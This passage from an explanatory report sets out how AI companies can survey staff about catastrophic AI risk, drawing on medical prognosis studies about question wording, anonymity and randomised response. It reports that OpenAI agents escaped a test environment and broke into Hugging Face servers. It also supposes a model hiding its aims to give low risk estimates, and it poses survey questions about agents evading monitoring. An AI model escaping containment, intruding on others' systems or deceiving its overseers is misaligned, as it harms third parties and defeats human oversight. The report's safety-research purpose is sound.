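METR also tested Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release. The model performed below expert level on the two tasks that needed the most judgement and open-ended reasoning, but it did so well on a task with a clear score to improve that METR saw signs of above-trend progress. METR tentatively concluded that these abilities were not enough to automate AI research fully or speed it up drastically. It also interviewed one Anthropic researcher, whose impressions agreed with the test results. Using staff opinion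 to support test results in this way is safer than relying on it as the main evidence.

### What other developers publish

Anthropic's rivals do not seem to have published staff surveys that an outsider could check in this way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the chance that AI agents working inside these companies would operate out of their developers' control. The exercise did not cover staff opinions of the models' abilities.

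Anthropic's surveys have attracted criticism partly because the company published enough detail to criticise. It reported the first answers of 11, 3 and 2 in the system card and gave METR the questions. It had also used such surveys before, and the contents of the card for Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model in the series, list one. If a company releases only a rating, an auditor can't check how it was reached, so the estimate deserves less trust.

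### A checklist for any published staff estimate

1. Write down the exact question that staff answered and the exact claim that the company makes. Check that the event, the deadline and the assumed conditions are the same in both.
2. Find the first answers, before any follow-up. Look in the most detailed document, since summaries often leave them out.
3. Account for everyone the company asked, and recalculate the result with each missing or unclear answer counted both ways.
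4. Look at the lowest and highest answers that staff could choose. If the lowest was "under 50%", the survey cannot by itself support a claim that something is very unlikely.
5. Allow for small numbers. When nobody out of *n* people says yes, up to about 3/*n* of similar staff could still hold the view. For 16 people this quick rule gives 19%, close to the exact 17%.
6. Check whether the company questioned people on both sides again, or only those with inconvenient answers.
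7. Find out whether the company decided beforehand which result would have changed its conclusion.
8. Work out which way each fault pushes, including towards alarm. Faults that all push one way suggest a biased result, while faults that push both ways mean a wider range of uncertainty.
9. Set the staff's opinions aside and see whether the remaining evidence would support the same conclusion.

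## Wording the question

The organiser of a new survey of AI staff can choose the wording, and that choice can greatly change the answers. Medical researchers have used several question formats to ask doctors about patients' survival, and compared the answers with what happened. Some of these formats suit questions about AI risk much better than others.

### A length of time or a chance by a fixed date

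Hui, Kilgore and colleagues (2011), in *The Accuracy of Probabilistic Versus Temporal Clinician Prediction of Survival*, compared two ways of asking for a prognosis. Eight physicians and 20 nurses assessed 151 patients with advanced cancer on admission to a palliative care unit. The clinicians answered the question "What is the approximate survival for this patient (in days)?" and gave the percentage chance that the patient would be alive after 24 hours, 48 hours, one week, two weeks, one month, three months and six months.

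The patients lived a median of 12 days. The physicians' median forecast was 14 days and the nurses' was 20, so asking how long a patient will live doesn't always produce very hopeful answers. Both groups were significantly more accurate when they gave percentages than when they gave lengths of time, but Hui and colleagues cautioned that they had judged the two formats by different criteria.

The criteria alone could produce a large gap between the two kinds of forecast. A length of time counted as accurate if it was within a third of the actual survival. A percentage counted if it was at least 70% for a patient who was still alive at that date, or at most 30% for one who had died. Suppose again that an ideal doctor knows that all the patients have the same constant daily chance of dying, this time with a median survival of 12 days. If the doctor forecasts 12 days for everyone, 24% of the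 forecasts are accurate. If the doctor uses the same knowledge to give the correct percentages, they count as accurate 94% of the time at 24 hours, 82% at one month and practically always at six months, but never at two weeks, because the correct percentage is then 45%, which is between the two cutoffs.

*Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer* shows the same effect with real forecasts. Its eight oncologists forecast survival only as a length of time, and a third of their forecasts were accurate by the usual test. When the researchers checked only whether each forecast correctly predicted if the patient would be alive at a fixed date, the same forecasts were 83% accurate at 12 weeks and 72% to 76% accurate at 24, 36 and 48 weeks. The review *Prognostication of survival in patients with advanced cancer* concludes that answers to probability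 questions are more accurate than answers to length-of-time questions, but one of the principles it lists is that accuracy depends on how one defines it.

The better argument for probabilities is that they seem to reduce bias. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, doctors chose one of ten survival ranges for each patient, from a week or less to more than 12 weeks, and then gave the chance that the same patient would be alive after 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 and 60 days. The chosen range was right for about a third of the patients, too long for 753 and too short for 465. The average probabilities were close to the actual survival rates at every date and, if anything, slightly too pessimistic. The average was 58.2% for 30 days, when 60.3% of patients were alive, and 43.1% for 60 days, when 43.2% were.

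Much of this difference arises because a single best guess leaves out the less likely outcome, which a percentage includes. Doctors chose a range beyond four weeks for 74% of the patients, and 62% lived that long. Suppose a doctor correctly thinks that each of a hundred patients has a 62% chance of living past four weeks. The doctor's best guess for each is a range beyond four weeks, but about 38 of them will die sooner.

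This problem is worse for AI risk, because the bad outcome is usually the less likely one. If a hundred employees each think there is a 10% chance of a serious incident this year, and the company asks whether they expect one, all hundred will say no.

The probabilities were less impressive for individual patients. The study measured them by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, on which lower is better. At 30 days the doctors scored 0.169. Giving every patient the group's average chance would have scored 0.239, so the doctors' knowledge of each patient removed about 29% of the error. (The paper gives 72%, apparently because it divides by the survival rate instead of by that baseline score.)

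*A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* found four studies that used probabilities, with c-statistics of 0.74 to 0.78. The c-statistic is the chance that a doctor gives a higher probability of survival to a patient who survives than to one who dies, so guessing would score 0.5. It depends only on how the doctor ranks patients. Halving every probability would not change it, so it cannot show whether the probabilities are too high or too low.

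"What is the chance that this happens by 31 December 2027?" works for both capability thresholds and catastrophes. Asking when something will happen can work for a capability threshold, because most people can answer "When will our models be able to replace our research staff?" But someone who thinks AI will probably never cause a catastrophe can't sensibly answer "How long until AI causes a catastrophe?" Asking about several dates also helps catch mistakes, since the chance that something has happened cannot fall as the date gets later.

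### The surprise question

To find patients who may need palliative care, some doctors use a question that needs no number: "Would you be surprised if this person died within the next year?" Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* that it is meant to counter doctors' optimism by making them consider whether death is possible, rather than whether it is likely.

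Gupta and colleagues pooled 56 groups with 68,829 patients in all. Asked whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a given period, doctors and nurses had answered "no" for 69% of the patients who died (the sensitivity) and "yes" for 69% of those who survived (the specificity). Only 40% of the patients given a "no" died within the period. The question worked best over short periods, with experienced respondents and in groups where many patients died.

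The results varied a lot between patient groups. In *The ‘Surprise’ Question in Haemato-Oncology*, among patients who died within a year, doctors had said they would be surprised by the deaths of 22 of the 52 in the oncology group and 41 of the 53 with blood diseases.

Doctors also disagree about what "surprised" means. In *An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care* (White, Oostendorp and colleagues, 2021), general practitioners in six European countries read 20 invented patient summaries, answered the surprise question for each and estimated the probability of death within 12 months. On average, the 250 doctors in the analysis consistently said they would not be surprised by a death once they rated its probability above 49.8%, which is far more than merely possible. This average threshold ranged from 41% in the Netherlands to 57% in Italy, and individual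 doctors varied much more. Over half were inconsistent, saying they would be surprised by one death but not by another they had rated less likely.

For AI, the question might be "Would you be surprised if one of our agents caused a billion dollars of damage this year?" If staff understand "surprised" as these doctors did, most of those who put the chance at 20% would say yes. The company would learn little more than from Anthropic's lowest answer of "<50%".

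Even if the surprise question worked as well as it does in medicine, it would provide little information about a rare event. With a sensitivity and specificity of 69%, an answer of "not surprised" multiplies the odds by about 2.2. If the chance was 1 in 1,000 beforehand, it would rise to only about 1 in 450. The question is more useful for screening. An organiser could list thirty possible incidents, have staff mark the ones that would not surprise them, and write probability questions about those.

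### Best, worst and typical cases

In a study by Stockler and colleagues, oncologists estimated how long 90%, 50% and the best 10% of similar patients would live. Most of the estimates were well calibrated, but 17% of patients outlived the best-case estimate, when 10% should have, so the oncologists were somewhat too pessimistic about the patients who lived longest. They also left the form blank for half of the eligible patients, who may have been harder to judge.

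Stockler and colleagues also proposed a shortcut that needs only the median. The typical range runs from half the median to double it, the worst case is about a sixth of the median, and the best case is three to four times the median. A patient with a median forecast of six months would have a typical range of three to twelve months, a worst case of one month and a best case of 18 to 24 months. The multiples come from an exponential survival curve, which assumes that the chance of dying stays constant over time. On that curve, 46% of patients live between half and double the median, compared with 61% in the study.

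The shortcut fails when survival follows a different curve. Smith-Uffen, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma*, tested similar multiples on 15 drug trials with 8,025 patients. For targeted drugs, a quarter of the median was a fair estimate of the worst case in four of the five groups they could check. For immunotherapy, it was too long in all ten. Patients who started on a combination of immunotherapy drugs had a median survival of 73 months in the one group followed for long enough. A quarter of that is about 18 months, but a tenth of such patients had died after about four. Smith-Uffen and colleagues suggest telling patients on immunotherapy what percentage of people are alive after one, two and five years.

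Nobody knows how the probability of reaching an AI capability threshold is spread over time. A company might get there within months because of one discovery, or it might take many years, much as immunotherapy fails some patients quickly and keeps others alive for a long time. An organiser should therefore ask staff directly for the dates by which they think there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of reaching the threshold. Calculating the 10% date from the 50% date could give a much later date than staff would.

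Imagining a group of similar cases is useful for risk as well. A developer could ask its staff, "Imagine 1,000 companies with the same models and safeguards as ours. In how many would this happen within a year?" This wording takes some of the attention off the respondent's own employer and makes a small probability easier to picture. Unlike the oncologists, staff have no records of similar cases to draw on.

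### The distribution before the best guess

Alexander and Christakis judged doctors' belief distributions to be less biased than their single best guesses. This evidence is thin because the measured gap was only about one standard error, and the survey did not test whether question order mattered. But there are good reasons to ask for the distribution first.

The most important problem with asking for a best guess is that the answer can leave out most of the risk. Suppose an employee is 90% sure that the company's safeguards work, which would make the yearly chance of a catastrophe 1 in 10,000, and sees a 10% chance that they have a serious hole, which would make it 1 in 100. Asked for a best guess, the employee may well give the figure for the likelier case, 1 in 10,000. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900, which is about eleven times as high. Employees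 are more likely to take both possibilities into account if they have just written them down.

The order also matters because people tend to stay close to the first number they think of. An employee who starts with "1 in 10,000" may then give a narrow range around it. Starting with the extremes leaves no such number to defend. A distribution is also harder to soften deliberately. A doctor can turn 30 days into 90 without anyone noticing, but softening a whole distribution means changing several numbers and keeping them consistent.

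The best-guess question should also specify either the median or the average. For risk, the organiser usually wants the average, because the median leaves out the serious hole in the example above.

### Small probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity, and also surveyed 912 American college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute listed ten examples of probabilities, including a coin toss (1 in 2) and death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked people to fill in X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%.

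The organisers changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show whether the "1 in X" format or the list of examples mattered more. People usually see percentages for things like elections and odds for things like lotteries, which may explain part of the difference. Neither figure is a neutral measure of what the graduates believed, and many of them had probably never thought of a number before they were asked. The follow-up didn't include the contest's AI experts or its superforecasters, who have good forecasting records. They are probably less sensitive to the format, but anyone surveying AI staff needs to check this.

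A list of answer options can have a similar effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey in which people at a Harvard talk chose among seven options for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The lowest option was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)", and five of the seven covered probabilities above 20%. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% option. In a 2023 survey, researchers answered nearly the same question by writing in any number, and their median was 5%.

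Most of that gap probably comes from the kind of people who attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which they say may have raised the answers. But the answer options would have distorted the result even with a typical audience. A person who thought the chance was one in a million had to choose "under 5%", which the analysis counted as 2.5%, so the average could never be lower than 2.5%. That option was also labeled "very unlikely or impossible", so someone who found a 4% chance of extinction terrifying had to describe it that way.

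The talk and the discussion after it raised the median to the 60–80% option, though the wording of the question stayed the same. What staff hear or read just before a question can therefore matter as much as the question, so any briefing should include the best arguments on both sides.

Doctors make a different error when an outcome depends on several events. SciTechDaily's *78% of Doctors Inflate Estimates of Medical Procedure Success* (2022) reports that researchers gave 215 obstetricians and lung specialists written cases in which a good outcome required two events. In one, a baby in the wrong position had to turn, and the mother then had to give birth without a caesarean. Of the doctors, 78% gave the good outcome a higher probability than at least one of the events it required, although an outcome can't be more likely than any event it requires. If each event has an 80% chance and they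 are independent, the chance of both is 64%. These doctors had an average of 25 years' experience.

In AI risk, this error can work in either direction. If a catastrophe requires an agent to gain access to a system, go unnoticed and then do great damage, staff who judge the whole sequence at once may rate it as more likely than one of its steps and so overstate the risk. They may also understate the risk when a safety argument requires the training, monitoring and access controls all to work, because judging these together may make them too confident in the argument.

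### Breaking a vague risk into dated events

The usual remedy is to ask about the steps separately. An organiser defines the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and writes down a route by which it could happen. Each step becomes a dated event that somebody outside the company could confirm. Each question after the first assumes that the previous step has happened. This wording matters because failures often have a common cause. If two safeguards each fail one time in ten and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred, but if the same mistake disables both, they could fail together one time in ten.

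Some of the early steps should be events that happen fairly often, because a year without a catastrophe hardly tests anyone's forecast of one. Questions about events with a 10% to 90% chance soon separate good forecasters from bad ones, as Hui and colleagues' two-week question would have done with a better scoring rule.

Splitting a risk into steps can make the estimated total too low. If a route has six steps and an employee gives each a 50% chance, the total is 1.6%. If each step really has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 11.8%, more than seven times as high. People may well underestimate steps in this way, because it is hard to fully imagine that all the earlier safeguards have failed. A list of steps also covers only the routes that somebody thought of. The questionnaire therefore also needs a question about the chance of the same harm by any route, and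 the organiser should compare the answer with the product of the steps.

The events that outsiders can confirm also differ somewhat from the events that matter. Whether an incident is confirmed depends partly on how hard the company looks for it, and Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts missed one. An employee's forecast that no incident will be confirmed could therefore prove correct even if one happens.

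Questions about near dates also hide some of the most important disagreements. Evan Hubinger thinks the risk from current models is low but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, so Hubinger's answers about 2027 might look much like a sceptic's. A question about 2036 can capture this disagreement, but accurate answers about 2027 wouldn't prove that the 2036 answers are accurate.

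### A model questionnaire

In this example, a company wants to know how likely its AI agents are to cause a catastrophe by acting without permission. The agents carry out long tasks on the company's computers. The corrected questions are listed in the order staff should answer them.

| Bad version | Corrected version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Title: "Survey to rule out serious risk from our agents" | Title: "Survey on AI agents". The introduction explains how the company will use the answers. | The bad title tells staff which answer the company expects. |
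| "Would you be surprised if one of our agents went rogue?" | "What is the chance that an outside body will confirm that one of our agents used a computer system without permission, by 30 June 2027? By 31 December 2027? By 31 December 2028?" | People disagree about what "surprised" and "rogue" mean. The new event has dates, and someone outside can check it. |
| "How likely is an agent to break into a system, avoid detection and cause a catastrophe?" | "Suppose an agent does this by 31 December 2027. What is the chance that no person notices for a week? Suppose nobody notices for a week. What is the chance that it leads to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage?" | People tend to overrate a chain of events when they judge it as a whole. |
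| "What is the chance of a catastrophe? Under 5% (very unlikely), 5–20%, 20–50%, over 50%" | "Suppose investigators with full access worked out the chance that our agents, by any route, cause that much harm during 2027. Divide 100 points among the answers they might reach: below 1 in a million, 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, and so on, up to above 1 in 10." | The old options cannot separate 4% from one in a million. The new ones can, and the points show how uncertain each person is. |
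| "What is your best guess of the risk? Very low, low, medium, high" | "Taking all those possibilities into account, what single figure would you give? Write it as a percentage and as 1 in X." | Words such as "low" have no fixed meaning. The best guess comes after the distribution, and writing it in two ways exposes slips. |
| "When will our agents be too capable to control?" | "By what date is there a 10% chance that, in an outside evaluator's test, our agents can work for a day without our monitoring noticing a forbidden task? A 50% chance? A 90% chance? You may answer 'never'." | A single date hides the chance that it happens early, and the old question assumed that it would happen. |
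| No question | "What figure would you give a regulator who asked for the chance of that much harm during 2027?" | The difference from the private figure shows whether people soften or exaggerate in public. |

Suppose an employee gives a 60% chance of unauthorised use by the end of 2027, a 10% chance that nobody notices for a week, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that this leads to great harm. The product is about 1 in 17,000. If the employee then gives 1 in 1,000 for such harm by any route, either they think about 94% of the risk comes from other routes, or one of the answers is a mistake. The form should show both figures and let the employee change any answer. The organiser should keep both the original and revised answers.

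The middle option in the new list, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, may still look like the normal answer. To find out how much the format matters, the organiser can randomly give half the staff the version in the table and the other half a version that asks for a single percentage before showing the options. With fewer than twenty people, only a very large difference would show up, but the format changed the public's answers by a factor of hundreds of thousands. If the two halves' answers differ by a factor of ten or more, the company doesn't yet have an estimate it can report as one number.

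## Choosing respondents and protecting their answers

Well-worded questions help little if the people answering them share a blind spot or are afraid to write down what they think. Christakis and Lamont suggested getting a second opinion on a prognosis from an experienced doctor who has had less contact with the patient, and the European Association for Palliative Care also thinks second opinions may help. For an AI company, the equivalent would be to ask people who did not build the system.

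### How good the evidence for second opinions is

Christakis and Lamont compared doctors forecasting different patients, with only one forecast per patient. Doctors whose forecasts were accurate had last examined the patient 19.5 days earlier on average, compared with 13.8 days for those who were too optimistic and 7.5 days for those who were too pessimistic. Distance may have improved their judgement. But doctors probably examine patients more often when their condition is changing, and those patients are harder to forecast, so the pattern could appear even if distance made no difference. The study's regression also linked long acquaintance with the patient to excessive pessimism, so a more detached doctor would mainly have corrected pessimism, when the larger problem was optimism.

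Gwilliam, Keeley and colleagues, in *Prognosticating in patients with advanced cancer*, found no benefit from detachment. They studied 1,018 patients recently taken on by 18 English palliative care services. Accuracy did not depend on how long the doctor or nurse had known the patient, and nurses who had seen the patient within the past day were more accurate than those who had not. But only two of the 136 doctors had known their patient for three months or more, so the study provides little evidence about attachments that form over years.

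Gwilliam and colleagues also tested whether doctors and nurses estimate survival more accurately together. A doctor and a nurse separately chose "days", "weeks" or "months or more" for each patient, and if they disagreed, they talked until they agreed. Doctors alone were right 56.3% of the time, nurses alone about 55%, and the joint estimates 57.5%. The joint estimates were significantly more accurate than the nurses' but not the doctors'. They were too long for 31% of patients and too short for 11%, much like the doctors' own.

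*The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* used the same procedure with 1,831 patients. The joint estimates were right for 62% of patients, too long for 27% and too short for 11%. Doctors and nurses shared a hopeful bias, which neither discussion nor averaging removed.

A whole team can also be too pessimistic. In *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients*, junior doctors, senior doctors and nurses in intensive care all overestimated deaths. Among patients they gave at most a 60% chance of survival, the survival rate was about 20 percentage points higher than predicted. Senior doctors were no better than junior doctors at distinguishing who would survive, with c-statistics of 0.75 and 0.78 respectively.

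When professions differ in how accurately they predict survival, it may be because they see different things. In *Specialist palliative medicine physicians and nurses accuracy at predicting imminent death*, a doctor and a nurse both predicted whether each of 27 patients would die within 72 hours. The nurses were right about 22 patients and the doctors about 17. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* describes a similar pattern in two other small studies. In one, nurses were better at predicting imminent death and doctors were better at predicting survival to three and six months. In the other, doctors did best at the first assessment, and auxiliary staff did best when death was close. These findings suggest choosing respondents who know different things, which has better support than choosing them for detachment or rank.

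A second opinion also helps only as much as the first person uses it. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) asked 283 palliative care staff to estimate five patients' chances of living two weeks, then revise their estimates after reading advice. Everyone got the same advice, but the researchers told half the staff that it came from an algorithm and the other half that it came from another clinician. On average, staff moved their estimates 44% of the way towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 31% when told it came from a clinician. The trial did not test whether the advice made them more accurate.

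If a company asks its engineers to consult an outsider and then report one figure, most of the outsider's view could therefore disappear, so the organiser should record the outsider's answer separately. It may also help to hide who gave which answer, because in the trial the adviser's label changed how much weight people gave to identical advice.

### Whom an AI company can ask

| Respondents | What they know | What they stand to gain or lose |
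|---|---|---|
| People who built the system | Its failures, unpublished test results, how the safeguards work in practice | Shares, pride and their colleagues' deadlines |
| Staff in other teams | How the system behaves in daily use, and the company's habits | The same shares, but less pride in this system |
| Former staff | How the company made decisions until they left | More freedom to speak, but perhaps shares, a confidentiality agreement, a grievance or a public warning to defend |
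| Outside evaluators | How models from several companies perform on the same tests | Future access, which the company controls, and a reputation for finding risks |
| Forecasters with good records | How often comparable events happen, and how to put numbers on uncertainty | Their record, and usually nothing that depends on the company |

Every group has some reason to skew its estimates. Safety staff who built the safeguards may want to believe they work, but their team may also get more money if the risk looks high. Evaluators may lose access to a company's next model if they criticise the company too harshly, but may struggle to justify their work if they never find anything. Former staff are useful for checking whether current staff are holding back, though their knowledge goes out of date within months.

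Forecasters have the least at stake, but they also know the least about the company. No outside forecaster could have known that Anthropic's biological filters were off on its contractors' platforms. A doctor who gives a second opinion reads the patient's notes first, and outside respondents need an equivalent file, shared under a confidentiality agreement, with test results, past incidents, a description of the safeguards and a list of known gaps. Even with the same information, the groups may disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that superforecasters' and domain experts' estimates of existential risk from AI differ by roughly a factor of ten. The organiser should therefore report each group's answers separately before combining them.

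Within each group, the organiser should pick people at random from a full list, because managers may pick people whose views they already know. Senior people shouldn't dominate the list, because the medical evidence gives little reason to expect them to be more accurate. In one study in the systematic review, nurses and junior doctors were more accurate than consultants and nurse managers.

The organiser also has to report how many people declined. Suppose a company invites 60 people, 40 answer, and four of those (10%) say that a serious incident is likely. If none of the 20 who didn't answer would have said so, the share of all 60 is 7%, and if all of them would have, it is 40%. People may not answer because they are busy, or because they have the most to lose by answering.

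### AI models as respondents

Companies can also ask AI models the question, which costs very little. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, their median was 5%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

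Such close agreement is less impressive from models than it would be from 241 people who had worked separately, because the models probably learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Adding ten models to a survey of ten employees would move the average towards 10% and make the group appear to agree more than it does.

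More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the ranges the models gave. These patterns could mean that better models understand the danger better, or that they have absorbed the published arguments more thoroughly.

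When a company rates its own risk, a model's answer is least useful in the most important case, where the model is hiding its aims and so has a reason to give a low figure. It is safer to have models search records for incidents and gaps that staff have forgotten, because people can check what the models find. Anthropic did this when it had a model compare its draft risk report with internal documents. If an organiser does ask models for estimates, those belong in a separate row of the results.

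### Writing answers down before discussing them

Both English studies had the doctor and the nurse answer before talking to each other. An AI company should also collect estimates before any discussion, because a discussion that starts with the boss's opinion can change the estimates without adding any information.

Suppose a manager thinks the chance of a serious incident is 1%, and four colleagues each privately think it is 10%. If all five write down their answers, the average is 8.2%. If the manager speaks first and each colleague moves 31% of the way towards the manager's figure, as the clinicians in the trial did, the colleagues say 7.2% and the average falls to 6%. The clinicians were responding to a colleague from another profession, and staff may well defer more to the person who decides their pay. An alarmed manager would distort the answers just as much in the other direction.

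Discussion is still useful, since one person may know about a fault that the others have missed. Before it starts, everyone should submit a written answer that nobody can change. The organiser then shows the group all the answers without names, and people speak in order from most junior to most senior. Everyone then answers again in private. The organiser keeps both sets and, if the second differs a lot from the first, asks what new fact or argument caused the change.

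### Following up with both sides

Some people will misread any question, so follow-up conversations are reasonable, but the organiser must hold them with everyone or with a random sample chosen before anyone has seen the answers. Anthropic's follow-up is an example to avoid because it covered only the staff whose answers suggested danger.

In an invented example, 15 of 60 employees say that a model has reached a threshold and 45 say that it has not. The organiser interviews 20 of them at random, five who said yes and 15 who said no. Two of the five withdraw their yes, and three of the 15 change to yes. If the rest of the staff would change their answers at the same rates, six of the 15 original yes answers and nine of the 45 no answers were mistaken, and the corrected count of yes answers is 18. If the organiser had interviewed only the people who said yes, the count would have fallen to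 nine.

With such a small sample, 18 is a rough figure, but some of its errors raise it and others lower it. The interviewer should use the same script with everyone and, if possible, not know what each person answered. It helps to start by asking people to explain the question in their own words, which reveals a misreading without suggesting that their answer was wrong. The published result should give the counts before and after the interviews, along with how many people misread the question and how many changed their minds.

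### Anonymity

Removing names may not be enough to hide who gave an answer. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* did not collect clinicians' names, but it estimated that 431 doctors and 777 nurses had taken part by assuming that forecasts from people of the same age, gender, seniority and profession at the same institution came from one person. A manager could use the same kind of details to work out who wrote "1 in 20". The form should therefore ask only for details that the analysis needs, and the organiser should not publish results for small groups, such as those with fewer than five people.

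If respondents are completely anonymous, nobody can interview them afterwards or check how accurate their forecasts were. A practical compromise is for an outside body to run the survey, give each person a code, and keep the list of names, so that the company sees only the codes. This protection is weaker than anonymity because the list could leak or a court could demand it, so the organiser has to tell staff that their answers are confidential but not anonymous.

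Hiding names also protects people who distort their estimates. An employee who wants a pause can write 50%, and one who wants a quick launch can write zero, without either having to defend the figure. Asking for a short written reason with each figure makes distortion harder. Writing style can identify people, so the outside body should paraphrase the reasons before anyone at the company reads them.

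### Randomised response

For the most sensitive questions, the organiser can use randomised response, a method the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. It mixes chance into the answers so that nobody can be sure what any one person's answer means. Suppose a company wants to know how many staff have softened a risk estimate, and asks 60 of them, "In the past year, have you told a manager that a risk was lower than you believed?"

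Each person rolls a die in private. Anyone who rolls a 1 must answer "yes", and anyone who rolls a 6 must answer "no". Everyone else tells the truth. If *p* is the true share of people who have softened an estimate, the expected share of "yes" answers is

1/6 + (4/6) × *p*

Suppose 27 of the 60, or 45%, answer "yes". Subtracting the one-sixth who had to say so because of their die roll leaves 28.3%, and dividing that by four-sixths gives 42.5%. So about 42.5% of staff have softened an estimate, though no individual has admitted it.

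This protection makes the estimate less precise. The margin of error at the 95% confidence level is about 19 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 24% to 61%. If everyone had answered a direct question honestly, the margin would have been about 12.5 points. The company would need nearly 140 respondents to get that margin with the die. These figures apply if the 60 respondents are a random sample of a much larger staff. If they are the whole team, the only uncertainty comes from the die, and the margin is about 14 points.

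The protection is also incomplete. In this example, someone who says "yes" has a 79% chance of having softened an estimate, up from 42.5% before they answered. Some people who roll a 1 will also refuse to give the required "yes". If half of those who rolled a 1 said "no", the estimated share of people who softened would be 12.5 percentage points too low.

This method doesn't work for rare views in small groups. If 5% of staff held a view, about 12 of the 60 would say "yes", compared with 10 if nobody held it, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of two. Randomised response is worth using only if staff have something to fear, because otherwise a direct question gives a more precise answer.

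### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what they had done.

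Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in July. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

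*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups in which Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a leak to the press. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They argued that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". Later that month, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

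The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. The three researchers have an interest in presenting themselves as people who spoke up for safety, and OpenAI has an interest in presenting the matter as one of confidentiality. No one has published a measurement of how afraid their former colleagues are, but staff can become more careful without knowing who is right. An employee who can't tell what the three did wrong may decide that the safest answer to a survey is the company's official one. Outside evaluators would also be affected, because they depend on staff being willing to talk to them.

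Fear can also keep people from giving low estimates. A safety team member who thinks the risk is tiny may worry about losing colleagues' respect by saying so, and the public warnings by AI staff in September may have increased that worry. The organiser should therefore promise the same protection for low answers as for high ones.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.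 OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face incident, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

This law would probably do little to protect survey respondents. An answer like "1 in 500" is an opinion about a probability, and a court might not accept it as a report of a specific danger. Engineers who train models but don't work on risk may fall outside the law's definition. The disclosures the law lists also don't include those made to a private non-profit such as METR.

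The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers more people, including contractors and former staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports that a company has broken the EU's AI Act. People who report a breach need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. If their employer then acts against them, it must prove that it had another reason. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, so it mostly helps people who work in Europe. It also protects reports of breaches, so a high estimate of risk would not qualify by itself.

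The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more relevant to surveys. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits them to promoting a healthy risk culture, in which, for example, staff can challenge decisions about risk, and those who assess it are independent enough to do so without bias. Other examples are that staff report in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it, that the company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year, and that it does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks.

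A survey about risk could include the code's questions about whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. If a third of respondents say they don't, the organiser has reason to distrust the risk estimates. Staff who are afraid to raise concerns may also be afraid to say so, so this is a good question to ask using the die.

Staff can rely on a company's promises only if they know what those promises are. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) has 16 questions for AI developers about their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic answered that it had a policy but had not made it public, and that it expected to share more soon. It may have done so since. One question was whether any employment or severance agreement contains confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that could deter people from disclosing risks. Former staff will want to know whether such clauses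 bind them before they answer a survey, so the organiser should get the company to waive the clauses in writing before sending invitations.

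## Combining the answers and correcting them

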